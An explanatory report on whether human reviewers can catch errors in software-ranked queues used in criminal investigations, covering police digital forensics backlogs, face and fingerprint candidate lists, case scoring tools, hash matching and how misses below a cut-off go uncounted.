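# Human oversight of automated triage in criminal investigations: can reviewers catch errors in ranked queues?

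## What is automated triage in a criminal investigation?

Automated triage is the use of software to decide in what order investigators examine items, or which items they examine at all. An item can be a text message, a photograph, a fingerprint, a face, a reported crime or a suspect. The word "triage" comes from medicine, where a nurse looks briefly at every patient and decides who needs a doctor first. Police software often sorts items before anyone has looked at them.

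Police use automated triage because of the volume of digital material in investigations. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, says that over 90% of reported crime has a digital element. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, published in July 2026, reports that an average fraud case contains more than 4 million documents and announces that officers will be able to use technology to identify, sort and compile files they now review by hand. Forces are already buying AI tools. Adoption has been rapid, and different forces have chosen different products, according to the College's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools*, a project begun in January 2026. Most of the forces' own evaluations suggest gains in productivity, but the College wants more robust evidence of how the tools affect investigations.

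Most systems work in the same way. Material arrives when officers seize a phone, a victim reports an assault, or a social media company flags an account. Software gives each item a score, which might measure how closely one face resembles another or how likely a crime is to end in a charge. Sorting the items by score produces a ranked queue, with those the software rates most important at the top. A person starts at the top and decides what each item is and what to do about it. A decision that departs from the software's score or recommendation is called an override. The person stops at the cut-off, which may be set by a rule or by lack of time, and nobody looks at the items below it.

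An item is relevant if it matters to the case, whether it points towards a suspect or away from one. Items that point away from a suspect matter legally because the prosecution has a duty, called disclosure, to give the defence material that could weaken the prosecution's case or help the accused. Software that has learned to recognise incriminating files may be poor at recognising files that support an alibi.

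### What police rank

Files and messages are the most obvious material for automated triage. The Dutch government's algorithm register lists a "threat-to-life" model, in use since April 2020, that searches messages for signs of planned murders, kidnappings and serious assaults. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life*, the Netherlands Forensic Institute developed it for intercepted messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network. Police obtained at least 25 million messages by infiltrating the network. For seized devices, Du and Scanlon (2019), in *Methodology for the Automated Metadata-Based Classification of Incriminating Digital Forensic Artefacts*, proposed a method that learns from the recorded results of past cases which files are likely to be suspicious, and recommends those files to an examiner, who makes the final decision.

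Some sorting happens earlier, at the scene. Horsman's *The COLLECTORS ranking scale for 'at‐scene' digital device triage* describes how first responders decide whether to seize a device, sometimes using software to preview its contents. Devices they leave behind never enter a queue.

Fingerprint and face searches return a candidate list, a short ranked list of possible matches from a database. According to the US standards institute NIST, in the usual fingerprint routine an expert studies the mark from the crime scene and decides whether to submit it, the system searches, and the expert compares the listed candidates by hand. In one set of NIST tests, each list held the 50 highest-scoring candidates, best first. Face searches work similarly. GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), an audit of the FBI by the investigative arm of the US Congress, described a service that searched more than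 30 million photos and returned between 2 and 50 of them, so nobody looked at the rest. In Britain, police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody images, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests of the system.

Software can rank reported crimes by how likely police are to solve them. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Research and Consultancy* page lists four British forces, including Kent, for which the Centre has built such tools. Kent's tool for minor assaults and public order offences went into daily use in January 2018. Control-room staff answer eight questions about a case, such as whether there is a named suspect, whether there is CCTV, and whether the victim supports a prosecution. The software then advises them what to do next, but does not show them the case's score.

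Triage can also rank people. The Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool (KIRAT) helps British forces decide which suspects in indecent-image cases to pursue first by identifying those who may pose a higher risk of sexually abusing a child in person. The College of Policing's *Analysis of the implementation and operational delivery of the Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool* reports that KIRAT's designers built it only for adult men and that it does not routinely take account of whether the suspect has access to children. Officers have to use their own judgement to account for that access.

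Software also helps triage reports from online platforms. American companies that find suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in the year. Staff and software together identified more than 53,000 of them as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Software recognises copies of images that analysts have already labelled, so staff can focus on new ones. Police receive the reports with labels attached and can arrange their own queue.

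### Order, cut-off and closure

"The software only prioritises" can describe three quite different arrangements.

In the mildest form of triage, the software changes the order and people still read everything. A mistake then delays an item, which can be grave if it is a death threat, but somebody will still read it. People can also review everything when the software divides results at a cutoff score. *Entering and Searching Prints in Case AFIS* (2024), a manual for fingerprint examiners from Maine's Latent Print Section, describes a system that marks results above a score of 3,500 as "IDENT" and those under it as "NON-IDENT". The manual calls this "a relatively arbitrary threshold" and holds examiners to the same rule for every result, whatever its label.

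When triage uses a cut-off, people review only the items that score above it, so the results depend heavily on where it is set, as British police face searches show. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the similarity score required for a possible match after testing in 2024 found more wrong suggestions for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned any possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. Neither percentage counts correct matches, so the figures don't show how many real suspects the stricter setting hid or how many innocent people it spared.

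Closing a case goes further than leaving a message unread, because a low score leads to a decision that ends the matter. A detective can go back to an unread message below a cut-off, but a closed case has an outcome on file, and the victim may have heard that police will take no further action. Kent's tool can advise staff to close a case pending further evidence, but only after they have answered a second set of questions about matters such as repeat victimisation, so a person handles every case, if briefly, before it closes. Some answers send the case to a supervisor.

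The first arrangement can turn into the second without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose 100 reports arrive each day, officers have time for 60, and they always take the highest-scored first. On the first day, 40 are left over. If the mix of reports stays the same, the top 60 from the next day outrank all of those 40. After a month, 1,200 reports are waiting, all from the bottom 40% of the scores, and no officer will ever open one, though the written policy may still say that officers read everything in order of priority.

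CyberTipline reports are triaged in a similar way. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups, describes a detective who arrives to find eight new reports on top of several urgent investigations. The detective must choose which to investigate, which to hand to local police and which to close. Officers told the researchers that they overlook reports that seem low priority but could reveal ongoing abuse if investigated. The reports provide little information for ranking them. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, from the same research, gives the example of two reports that each show one person uploading one image. Only one of the uploaders is abusing a child, and nothing in either report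 shows which one. Delay could also lead to the loss of evidence, because platforms at that time had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time police asked for it. Congress has since extended the period to a year.

Reviewers who trust the ranking may also read less of the queue. In *Next Generation Identification system*, Tom, Knorr and Davis (2022) found that a more accurate algorithm had reduced the number of candidates that examiners in the FBI's fingerprint units compare per search. When the top candidate outscored the runner-up by 1,200 points or more, it was the right one in 99.3% of trials. Stopping early is sensible at that rate, but it is still a cut-off below which candidates go unexamined.

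### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

A ranking can go wrong by placing an irrelevant item high or a relevant item low. Where the software applies a cut-off, moving it reduces one error but increases the other. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that, with cameras that scan passers-by, a lower threshold wrongly flags more people and a higher one misses more wanted people. Reviewers see the irrelevant items ranked above the cut-off but never see the relevant ones below it.

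Suppose a man is suspected of an assault outside a pub, and a reviewer has time to read only five of ten messages from his phone.

| Rank | Message | Relevant? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat against the victim | Yes | Reviewer recognises it |
| 2 | Joke about killing a video-game monster | No | Reviewer dismisses it |
| 3 | Plan to meet friends at the pub | Yes | Reviewer recognises it |
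| 4 | Angry complaint to a landlord | No | Reviewer dismisses it |
| 5 | Remark about the victim under a nickname | Yes | Reviewer reads it and misses the point |
| 6 | Takeaway order | No | Nobody reads it |
| 7 | Birthday greeting | No | Nobody reads it |
| 8 | "Still stuck on the train", sent at the time of the attack | Yes | Nobody reads it |
| 9 | Football score | No | Nobody reads it |
| 10 | Advertisement | No | Nobody reads it |

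Lawyers who use software to sort documents, a practice they call technology-assisted review, had to agree on words for this sort of thing some time ago. Grossman and Cormack (2013), in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*, compiled a common vocabulary because people were using one term for several things and several terms for one. Four measures matter for a ranked queue:

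- Prevalence is the share of all items in the collection that are relevant. Four of the ten messages are, so it is 40%.
- Recall is the share of all relevant items that the software places above the cut-off: three of four, or 75%.
- Reviewer sensitivity is the share of the relevant items shown to a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as relevant. She recognised two of the three, or 67%.
- The elusion rate is the share of items below the cut-off that are in fact relevant. Here that is one of five, or 20%.

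The share of relevant messages that the investigation finds is the software's recall multiplied by the reviewer's sensitivity. Here that is three quarters times two thirds, or one half, which matches the two relevant messages found out of four. The two misses need different remedies. A second reader, or a less tired one, might catch the nickname in message 5. Reading the top five more carefully won't uncover message 8, which could clear the suspect, because it isn't among them. If asked about the software, the reviewer would probably say it was a bit over-cautious, since the only mistakes she saw it make were ranking two irrelevant messages too high, one a joke and the other involving a landlord.

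In tests of the British face-search system at the setting police use, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. This figure is the algorithm's recall, measured with photographs of people whose identities the testers already knew. It doesn't measure how often the operator then picks the right face from the list, though it can easily be mistaken for the accuracy of the whole process.

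Real queues also tend to have far lower prevalence than 40%. NCMEC escalated 53,000 reports in 2025, or about one in 400, and that share includes only the urgent reports that a person or system noticed.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as when an examiner accepts the top candidate on a list although the details do not fit. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no prompt came, as when an officer drops a line of inquiry because the face search returned nobody, even though other evidence points to a suspect.

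*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, reports that both forms occur when decision aids are imperfect. It also covers complacency, a related problem in which people pay less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Early experiments on automation bias tested students and professional pilots, whose work differs from that of a detective reviewing a phone download, but the findings are a reason not to assume that experience alone will protect a reviewer.

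Whether missing message 8 is a case of automation bias depends on why the reviewer stopped. If a rule told her to stop at five, the fault lies with the cut-off. If she had time to read all ten but stopped because the rest had low scores, she made an error of omission, which is a form of automation bias.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. It can occur without automation. For example, a detective who is sure of the suspect's guilt might open message 8 and take it for a made-up alibi. But a ranking can also create the belief. An examiner may take the face at the top of a list to be the suspect's, then see the resemblance and discount the differences. In its guidance, the US Department of Justice (DOJ) tells police to review the top candidates by hand before focusing on any one of them, and to treat a result only as a lead.

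## How much human review remains after the software has sorted the material?

A message on a seized phone goes through a series of decisions before anyone reads it, most of them about the phone or the case rather than the message. In England and Wales, a digital forensics unit, the police laboratory that extracts and examines data from devices, makes many of these decisions. *Rationing Bytes*, by Rappert, Wheat and Wilson-Kovacs, describes how four such units in England cope with more devices than they can examine. The researchers observed the units for about 130 hours in 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 45 forensic practitioners, expert witnesses and police officers. The table follows one message through the decisions they describe.

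| Stage | What a person looks at | Does anyone read the message? |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The device, sometimes with a preview of its contents | Rarely |
| Choice of devices to submit | The facts of the case and the list of devices | No |
| Search with triage software | The hits from a preset search | Only if the message is a hit |
| Priority scoring | An officer's answers on a form | No |
| Queue | Nothing | No |
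| Examination | Keyword hits, and whatever else the examiner opens | Possibly |
| After the examiner has found enough | Nothing more | No |
| Handover to the investigating officer | The examiner's report, or a basic extraction from the phone | Possibly |

Staff concentrate their effort on deciding which cases to accept. Team leaders in the four units estimated that they spent up to half of every day managing submissions and triage.

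### Triage before the laboratory

Wilson-Kovacs had already studied triage in the same units. *Effective resource management in digital forensics* draws on 120 hours of observation between January 2017 and September 2018 and on 43 interviews, including 32 with forensic staff and six with police officers involved in triage. These four forces used triage to rule out devices altogether, while some others use it only to decide which devices to examine first. Officers ran software that searched a device for preset keywords and pictures, and a device with no hits might never reach an examiner.

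There was a good reason to do this, since one unit's internal survey, carried out before it introduced triage in 2007, found that about 70% of seized devices held nothing of value to the investigation. But the survey doesn't show whether the software drops the right devices. A force could discard 70 devices in every 100 and still lose several of the 30 that mattered. Rappert and colleagues point out that evidence missed on one device may turn up on another of the suspect's devices. That is plausible for a collection of images copied between machines, but less reassuring for a single message that supports an alibi.

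The people running the software were mostly police officers rather than forensic specialists. Each force had assigned triage to between 50 and 200 officers on top of their normal work. Forces routinely offered training, but one examiner estimated that only about 20 of the 40 or 50 officers on the local list were active. A team leader said officers who went six months without doing a triage forgot how. Senior investigating officers, who also had full caseloads, were responsible for supervising them and deciding which devices went forward. Another team leader said everyone involved was doing it as a favour to the force.

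Examiners knew the limits of the software. Some packages could not search deleted files properly, and one team manager would not rely on triage in a case of ongoing abuse. "If the triage tool finds nothing, it doesn't mean that there is nothing," one examiner told Wilson-Kovacs. Officers' understanding of these limits varied considerably.

Triage substantially reduced the number of items sent to the laboratories, but submissions stayed high and backlogs persisted. The study did not measure how often triage discarded a device that held evidence.

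### The Case Prioritization Matrix

Devices that remain after triage join a queue, and in most forces a scoring tool determines their place in it. The now-closed National Policing Improvement Agency issued one such tool, the Case Prioritization Matrix, in 2011. For *Managing Policing Demand for Digital Forensics through Risk Assessment and Prioritization*, Wilson-Kovacs and Wilcox gathered data from 35 forces between 2018 and 2021, including 81 interviews and 270 hours of observation in four of them. They found that 25 forces used the Matrix, some in an altered form. Another four used KIRAT, a tool for ranking suspects in indecent-image cases, two used a general policing tool called THRIVE, and the last four ranked cases without a formal risk tool.

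The officer in charge of a case fills in a form with 38 questions, such as how important the digital evidence is and whether the suspect is in custody. Each answer carries points that the officer can't see. The software adds them up, and a gatekeeper in the forensics unit checks the total against the facts of the case. In the original version, the total had these consequences:

| Score | Work should start within | Examination time |
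|---|---|---|
| 350 and over | 1 month | More than 24 hours |
| 250–349 | 2 months | 8–24 hours |
| 150–249 | 3 months | Less than 8 hours |
| Below 150 | No examination | None |

So the score determines whether an examiner opens the device and limits how long the examiner spends on it. A low score can leave a message unread even after its case has been accepted.

Low-priority cases typically gain a point for each day they wait. A case that enters at 150 therefore reaches the middle band after 100 days, which guards against new cases outranking old ones forever. A case that scores 149 gains no points for waiting unless someone revises its score.

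The main criticism of the Matrix is that it gives less weight to offences whose risks it does not cover. Its baseline is the indecent-image case, because such cases make up about 80% of submissions. It does not cover harassment, stalking, suicide or newer offences such as upskirting, and gatekeepers said it could not account for an imminent court date. Since the score is a sum, a danger that no question covers adds nothing to it. An officer with a stalking case has to fit the danger into a broader category, such as ongoing risk of physical or sexual harm. One gatekeeper complained that a large share of all cases ended up in that category, from a suspect contacting a child to a suspect whom a drugs gang might punish over stolen drugs. The options for more and less serious risks were only one point apart.

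People do correct the scores. In the four units the researchers observed, almost a third of cases went on hold until the officer supplied more information. In some other forces, 75% of submissions needed re-assessment, re-scoring or more detail. One gatekeeper had written special justifications to get phones examined quickly in live abuse cases, where the data could keep a suspect in custody.

But the gatekeepers could not see how the ranking they were correcting was produced. None of the 26 forensic managers interviewed understood how the algorithm worked, and two gatekeepers in the same unit could score the same information differently. Officers had learned to guess which answers earned points. Some described digital evidence as key to a case when they also had other evidence. Rappert and colleagues heard from officers who changed the entries on a rejected form until the unit accepted it.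 One officer took cakes to the unit when asking it to examine more devices than the rules allowed. The unit may still accept a stalking case that the Matrix undervalues, but that depends partly on how hard the officer pushes for it.

This is unusually direct evidence of people reviewing a police ranking in their daily work. However, the gatekeepers judged cases from forms, which is a different task from judging messages in a list. And because nobody knew which cases deserved a high score, the studies can show that people changed scores often, but not whether the changes improved the ranking.

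### Backlogs, staffing and knowing when to stop

In its 2022 report, *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics in their investigations*, the police inspectorate HMICFRS counted more than 25,000 devices awaiting examination and warned that the total was incomplete. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, which published *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* in February 2026, put the figure at 20,000, nearly constant since 2019, according to ITV News' *Reporting the case is my biggest regret* (2026).

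The apparent fall from 25,000 to 20,000 may not be real. Jayne Meir, who leads on digital forensics for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in December 2025 that the number was about the same as in 2022. She also explained that forces start counting at different stages (*Forensic science*, 2025, transcript). A phone can sit in police hands for weeks or months before anyone submits it to the unit, and only some forces count it during that time.

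Delays vary widely between police forces. In 2025 Computer Weekly obtained figures under freedom of information law for its article *The digital forensics crisis in policing*. Greater Manchester Police had 1,349 devices waiting. The City of London Police had 76, none of which had waited more than a month, while in Northern Ireland 112 devices had waited for over a year. A high priority score does not guarantee a short wait. In one of the units that Rappert and colleagues observed, computers in the top priority band had been in the queue for more than eight months, although the target was one month.

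Staffing explains part of this. The smaller forces in the triage study had about 10 examiners each and the larger ones 13. Computer Weekly reported that around half of the units had vacancies in 2025. Hertfordshire had 23 full-time staff and 11 unfilled posts, and Kent had the equivalent of 36 full-time staff and needed 10 more. More staff can help reduce a backlog. Forensic Magazine's *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog* reports that by June 2026 the state's laboratory had assigned every phone case it held, after hiring staff and changing its workflow. Waits had previously lasted several months.

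Once examiners start searching a device, they must decide when to stop. One told Computer Weekly that "knowing when to stop" was the most stressful part of the job. Six more hours on one computer might settle the status of a single image, while the same hours on the next case might uncover 30,000. The examiner tried to judge how much evidence would secure a conviction, moved on, and worried at night about not having done enough. In cases of possessing indecent images, units can set an evidence threshold and stop once they reach it. That makes sense if the aim is to prove possession, but it risks missing a child whom nobody has identified and who appears in one of the unopened files.

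Investigators also stop between devices. Meir said that in a case with 30 phones, a unit might examine ten, then another ten, and leave the last ten until shortly before the final charging decision. She acknowledged that some lower-priority computers wait more than 12 months.

### How much can anyone read?

A rough calculation shows how far these numbers are from a full review. The share of items that people can read is:

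share read = staff hours available ÷ (number of items × hours per item)

A unit of 10 examiners who each read for 30 hours a week has 300 hours of reading time. If 20 devices arrive each week with 100,000 messages, images and other files on each, and a person needs five seconds per item, reading all 2 million items would take about 2,780 hours. The examiners could therefore read about 11% of them. The number of examiners comes from the triage study, and the other inputs are assumptions that a force could replace with its own figures.

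| Assumption changed | Share of all items read |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 20 examiners instead of 10 | 22% |
| 2 seconds per item instead of 5 | 27% |
| 30 seconds per item instead of 5 | 2% |
| Software sets aside 70% of items first | 11% |

In the last row, the software sets aside 70% of the items, and the examiners can read 36% of the 600,000 that remain. They would be reading exactly as many items as before, though a force might misread the higher percentage and report that human review had more than tripled. Whether the investigation had improved would depend on what was in the 1.4 million items that the software set aside.

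The starting figure probably overstates how much examiners can review, since they also have to extract data, write reports and answer prosecutors. Investigating officers do some of the reading themselves, but that is unlikely to close a gap this large. Under the Matrix, a medium-priority case gets 8 to 24 hours of examination. At five seconds per item, that is enough time to review between 6% and 17% of one phone with 100,000 items on it, and the case may involve several phones.

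Fraud cases are even harder to review. The average case has 4 million documents, which would take over 33,000 hours to read at 30 seconds each. Five investigators who each read for 1,500 hours a year would need more than four years.

### Child abuse material

Automated triage is most advanced for child sexual abuse material, which accounted for about three quarters of the work in the units that Rappert and colleagues studied. The main technique is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each file on a device and compare it with the hashes of files that investigators have already labelled. Identical files have identical hashes, and some kinds of hash can also match files that have been resized or compressed. British police keep their labelled files in a national collection, the Child Abuse Image Database.

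A match means somebody has looked at a copy of the image, though perhaps years ago and in another police force. If the label is wrong, the error carries into every later case that relies on it, unless someone opens the file again.

Other tools use classifiers to sort images that nobody has labelled; the next section covers their accuracy. Vendors make large claims for such pre-sorting. Forensic Focus' *How Semantics 21 Are Using Global Intelligence To Pre-Categorise Up To 70%* (2026), written by the vendor, advertises a system that draws on 3.7 billion contributed records. "Up to 70%" is a best-case sales figure, and it doesn't measure how many of the labels are right or how many an examiner still checks.

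There is also a case for having people view less of this material. A study by Paul Gullon-Scott, a former police investigator, found that 70% of digital forensics investigators reported some level of distress and 30% reported high to severe vicarious trauma, according to Computer Weekly. Requiring a person to open every file would add to that harm, and most of the extra images they viewed would be ones police already know. Reviewers' time is better spent on new images and a sample of the automatic labels.

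Before any of this, police have to decide whose devices to seize. Britain's National Crime Agency passes suspected indecent-image cases to local forces in what the College of Policing calls unprecedented volumes. The forces use KIRAT to rank the suspects, but many also use local tools, so the same suspect could rank differently in two forces. The College lists a doctoral project at the University of Leicester that will survey the heads of the responsible units nationwide, then interview the sergeants who make the decisions, to find out how they combine KIRAT's result with their own judgement. The project is due to finish in February 2030.

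Many cases begin with a report from an online platform, and the volume of these reports alone limits human review. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 58,000 a day. Spending one minute on each would take 355,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 240 people.

A company that finds a hash match can report the file automatically without anyone there opening it, so the first person to see that copy may be a police officer. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a US federal appeals court ruled that an officer should have got a warrant before opening four email attachments that Google had reported after an automatic match, because no Google employee had opened them. Other federal appeals courts have allowed officers to open matched files without a warrant. Where the *Wilson* rule applies, an officer must decide how urgent a file is, and whether to seek a warrant, before seeing what it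 shows.

### The tools now on trial

Meir told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that about a third of forces in England and Wales already use automation to review large amounts of digital material. Lord Burnett, a former head of the judiciary, asked her whether the search covered material that could clear a suspect. She said it did, but that the first aim was to identify quickly which devices held material of interest, such as child abuse images. The rest of the material remained available, though the capacity calculation suggests that reviewers might never read it.

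The government wants many more forces to use such tools. In June 2026 it launched PoliceAI, a national centre hosted by the College of Policing, with £75 million over three years. The government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, says up to ten forces will pilot tools that help officers triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence. *A new chapter for AI in policing*, by the technology trade body techUK, adds that the centre is working on tools to identify and categorise child abuse material, partly to reduce officers' exposure to it. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that police are also developing tools with the American software company Palantir to analyse data extracted from phones.

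What a person will still have to check is much less clear. *AI to transform police evidence handling in landmark reform*, Public Sector Executive's article on the planned change in disclosure law, reports that officers will remain responsible for oversight but gives no minimum amount of material they must read. The government's announcement cites a kidnapping case in which 800 hours of footage took three hours to review and led to an early guilty plea, but it gives no figure for how much of the footage an officer watched. One person watching at normal speed for three hours could have seen less than 0.4% of it.

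The Australian Federal Police have a firmer rule that a person must review AI outputs before anyone uses them, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026), a summary of the force's public statement on AI. The force doesn't describe in detail how it uses AI, to protect sensitive capabilities, so outsiders can't tell how the rule works in practice.

British evaluation plans focus on the software rather than the officers using it. The government promises independent tests of AI models for accuracy and bias, and a public register of police AI tools, with a first version due by autumn 2026. A College of Policing evaluation that began in January 2026 looks more closely at daily practice. The College, working with the consultancy Crest Advisory, planned to compare the tools' capabilities and costs, study how a small group of forces had introduced them, and develop standard measures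 for later research. The evaluation's published aims do not include measuring how much material officers still read or how many relevant items they miss.

The project was due to finish in April 2026 with options for a future study of the tools' impact. The PoliceAI pilots run over 2026–27, and the government plans to extend the tools to every force in 2027. Unless the impact study starts soon, most forces will have the tools before its results are available.

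## What happens to items ranked too low to be examined?

Usually nothing happens to them. A detective can go back to them, but a low score gives no reason to. The cost to the investigation follows from the formula that applied to the ten messages in the pub case:

share of relevant items found = recall × reviewer sensitivity

Reviewer sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so the share found can't exceed the software's recall, however good the reviewers are.

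Suppose a phone holds 100,000 messages, of which 200 are relevant. The software ranks 180 of the 200 in the top 5,000, a recall of 90%. Reviewers read those 5,000 messages and recognise 90% of the relevant ones, so they find 162, or 81% of the 200. Of the 38 they miss, 18 were among the messages they read and 20 were ranked too low to be examined.

Retraining reviewers or adding more can only help a force find more among the 5,000 messages they read. If a second person read the same messages, was as good as the first and made independent mistakes, the two together would find about 178. A third reader would add one or two more. To find the 20 below the cut-off, the force has to improve the ranking, move the cut-off or search the rest of the phone in some other way.

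### Why nobody notices

If the review system logs who opened each message and how they marked it, a supervisor can check a few of those decisions and find a mistake among the 18 messages that reviewers passed over. The 20 relevant messages that nobody opened have only a low score, as do 94,980 irrelevant ones. Only one in 4,750 low-ranked messages is relevant, so an officer who opened 100 of them at random would have a 98% chance of finding nothing relevant and might reasonably conclude that the software was working well.

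Occasionally an unread message comes to light anyway, perhaps because the victim's phone holds the same conversation or a defence expert finds it. These discoveries are too haphazard to be used to calculate a miss rate.

The force also cannot work out the miss rate from its own case records. Outcomes are known only for the items that somebody chose to examine, which machine learning researchers call the selective labels problem. In the example, the force knows of 162 relevant messages, all of which the software ranked above the cut-off, so recall appears to be 100%. The same calculation would give 100% for a very poor tool, because unread messages are never counted as misses.

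The problem gets worse if the force uses its reviewers' decisions to retrain the tool. The 18 relevant messages that reviewers passed over would carry the label "irrelevant", so the next version would learn to rank similar messages lower. Reviewers may then never see such messages on the next phone.

Gaps in the original ranking can also grow. Suppose half the relevant messages in a large collection are in English and half are in a second language, and reviewers can read 1,000 messages per round. The tool learned mainly from English, so it first picks 900 English messages and 100 in the second language. In each language, one in ten of its picks is relevant. Reviewers recognise 90% of the relevant English messages but only 60% of the others, which they read in machine translation. After each round, the force retrains the tool, which then divides the next 1,000 places between the languages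 in proportion to the relevant messages reviewers found in each.

| Round | English messages read | Second-language messages read | Relevant messages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 87 |
| 2 | 931 | 69 | 88 |
| 4 | 968 | 32 | 89 |
| 6 | 986 | 14 | 90 |

By the sixth round, reviewers see almost no messages in the second language, although half the evidence is in that language. They are finding more relevant messages than before, so the tool appears to be improving by the force's own figures.

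Real tools score each message separately instead of sharing out places by language, so the decline would be less regular. The decline also depends on reviewers being worse at the second language. If they were equally good at both, the split would stay at 900 to 100 and the original gap would not grow. If reviewers also read a random sample of the messages the tool did not pick, the next version could be trained on what this one missed.

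### Tests that counted the misses

Someone has to examine everything, including the material the software rejected, to count what it misses. *Measuring Accuracy of Automated Parsing and Categorization Tools and Processes* (James, Lopez-Fernandez and Gladyshev, 2014) reports two small comparisons of this kind. In the first, adapted from earlier work by Goss, an investigator fully examined five devices that a triage tool had also searched.

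| Device | Relevant items in the full examination | Relevant items the tool found | Irrelevant items the tool returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 16 | 200 |
| 5 | 34 | 4 | 22 |

The tool missed an average of 60% of the relevant items per device across the five devices, but only 19% when all items were pooled (it found 224 of 277). The difference comes from device 3, where every relevant item was already in a database of known illegal files, so the tool only had to match hashes. On the other four devices, it found 24 of 77 items, or 31%. A force could accurately report a recall of either 40% or 81% from this test, but a detective couldn't use either figure to predict how the tool would perform on a phone full of new material.

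Device 2 held only one relevant item, which pointed away from the suspect. The tool missed it and returned five irrelevant items instead. James and colleagues attributed the poor result to the tool's inability to consider the context of the case.

This tool was meant to finish at the scene within about two hours, and it is more than a decade old. Current software may do much better. The full examination is also an imperfect standard, because an investigator can overlook things too, and the count excludes any item that both the investigator and the tool missed.

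In the second comparison, five people used a slower preview tool, which took one to two days in a laboratory, to decide which of five devices needed a full examination. All the cases involved suspected child abuse material. An expert had already examined every device and found illegal files on two of them, but the previewers did not know the results. All five previewers selected both of those devices for full examination, so none wrongly excluded a device.

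That result is reassuring, but it comes from only ten decisions about two devices. Previewers who wrongly excluded one in ten devices with illegal material would still get all ten decisions right about a third of the time. Their caution also used up much of the time that previewing was supposed to save, since they asked for a full examination in nine of the 15 decisions about devices with nothing illegal on them.

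The previewers did overlook files. On the device where the expert found 19 illegal images, the only previewer with experience of in-depth examinations missed 13, while three of the novices missed none. The experienced previewer still found enough to send the device on for full examination, so the missed files did not affect the decision. Such misses are harmless when a full examination follows, but they would matter much more if the preview were the last review or if the case depended on one message rather than a collection of images.

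James and colleagues point out that previewers cannot know what they are missing, because they do not carry out the full examination. To address this, the police unit they worked with still sent some devices for full examination regardless of what the preview had found.

Some methods leave material out even earlier. *Methods and Tools of Digital Triage in Forensic Context* (Jusas, Birvinskas and Gahramanov, 2017) describes one that copies only the disk regions likely to hold evidence. In tests, it was 3 to 13 times faster than a standard copying tool, but its accuracy in selecting regions ranged from 54% to 95%, and faster copying was less accurate. If police return the computer after a partial copy, they may not be able to examine the rest later.

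### Matching cartridge cases to guns

Ballistic imaging offers a larger test, in which the researchers knew the right answer to every search. A gun leaves marks on each cartridge case it fires. The software compares an image of those marks with images in a database and returns a list of candidates. Examiners check the promising ones under a microscope, which takes four to six hours each, including paperwork. Examiners can't do that for hundreds of guns, so the system's operators usually looked at the top ten candidates.

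De Kinder, Tulleners and Thiebaut (2004), in *Reference ballistic imaging database performance*, built a database of Remington cartridge cases, one from each of 600 police pistols of almost identical design. They searched it with other cartridge cases from randomly chosen pistols in the set. When the new case was also a Remington, the right pistol appeared in the top ten in 23 of 32 searches (72%). With five other brands, it did so in only 34 of 160 searches (21%), ranging from 12 of 32 for Speer to 2 of 32 for Federal.

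Random choice would put the right pistol in the top ten about 1.7% of the time, so the software was useful. But in roughly four out of five searches with a different brand, the right pistol was not in the top ten, so even a careful examiner who checked all ten could not have found it.

The operators also wrongly excluded about 10% of the samples when they chose, without knowing the answers, which candidates should go to the microscope. De Kinder and colleagues call this a low estimate because the ranking was so poor for other brands. An operator can't wrongly reject a match that isn't on the list, so a poor ranking lowers reviewers' measured error rate.

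True matches generally ranked lower as the database grew from 50 pistols to 600. Even with no change in the software or the evidence, a true match can fall from number 8 one year to number 15 the next because other guns have been added. If the candidate list has a fixed length, that fall can push the match off it.

Later imaging methods did far better. NIST (2007) tested three-dimensional measurements on 108 cartridge cases, nine from each of 12 pistols. For 107 of the 108, the other eight cases from the same pistol all appeared in at least one of two top-ten lists, one for each type of mark. But this collection was much smaller, and the earlier experiment shows why size matters. The 2004 figures are best read as a warning about how far recall can fall when the evidence differs from the reference material, not as an estimate for current systems.

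### Abusive messages

Text messages are closer to what most detectives review, and the published evidence on them is mostly about speed. The Forensic Capability Network (2025), a national forensic science body funded by the National Police Chiefs' Council, spent 12 months with the University of Warwick testing language models on threats and abuse against women and girls. In one test, a model took just over a minute to find three aggressive phrases in 456 messages, about 21 times faster than an average investigator.

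The Network describes the models as accurate but gives no miss rate. Even if those three phrases were the only ones to find, three are too few to estimate recall reliably. A model that missed half of all abusive phrases would still find all three in one test out of eight.

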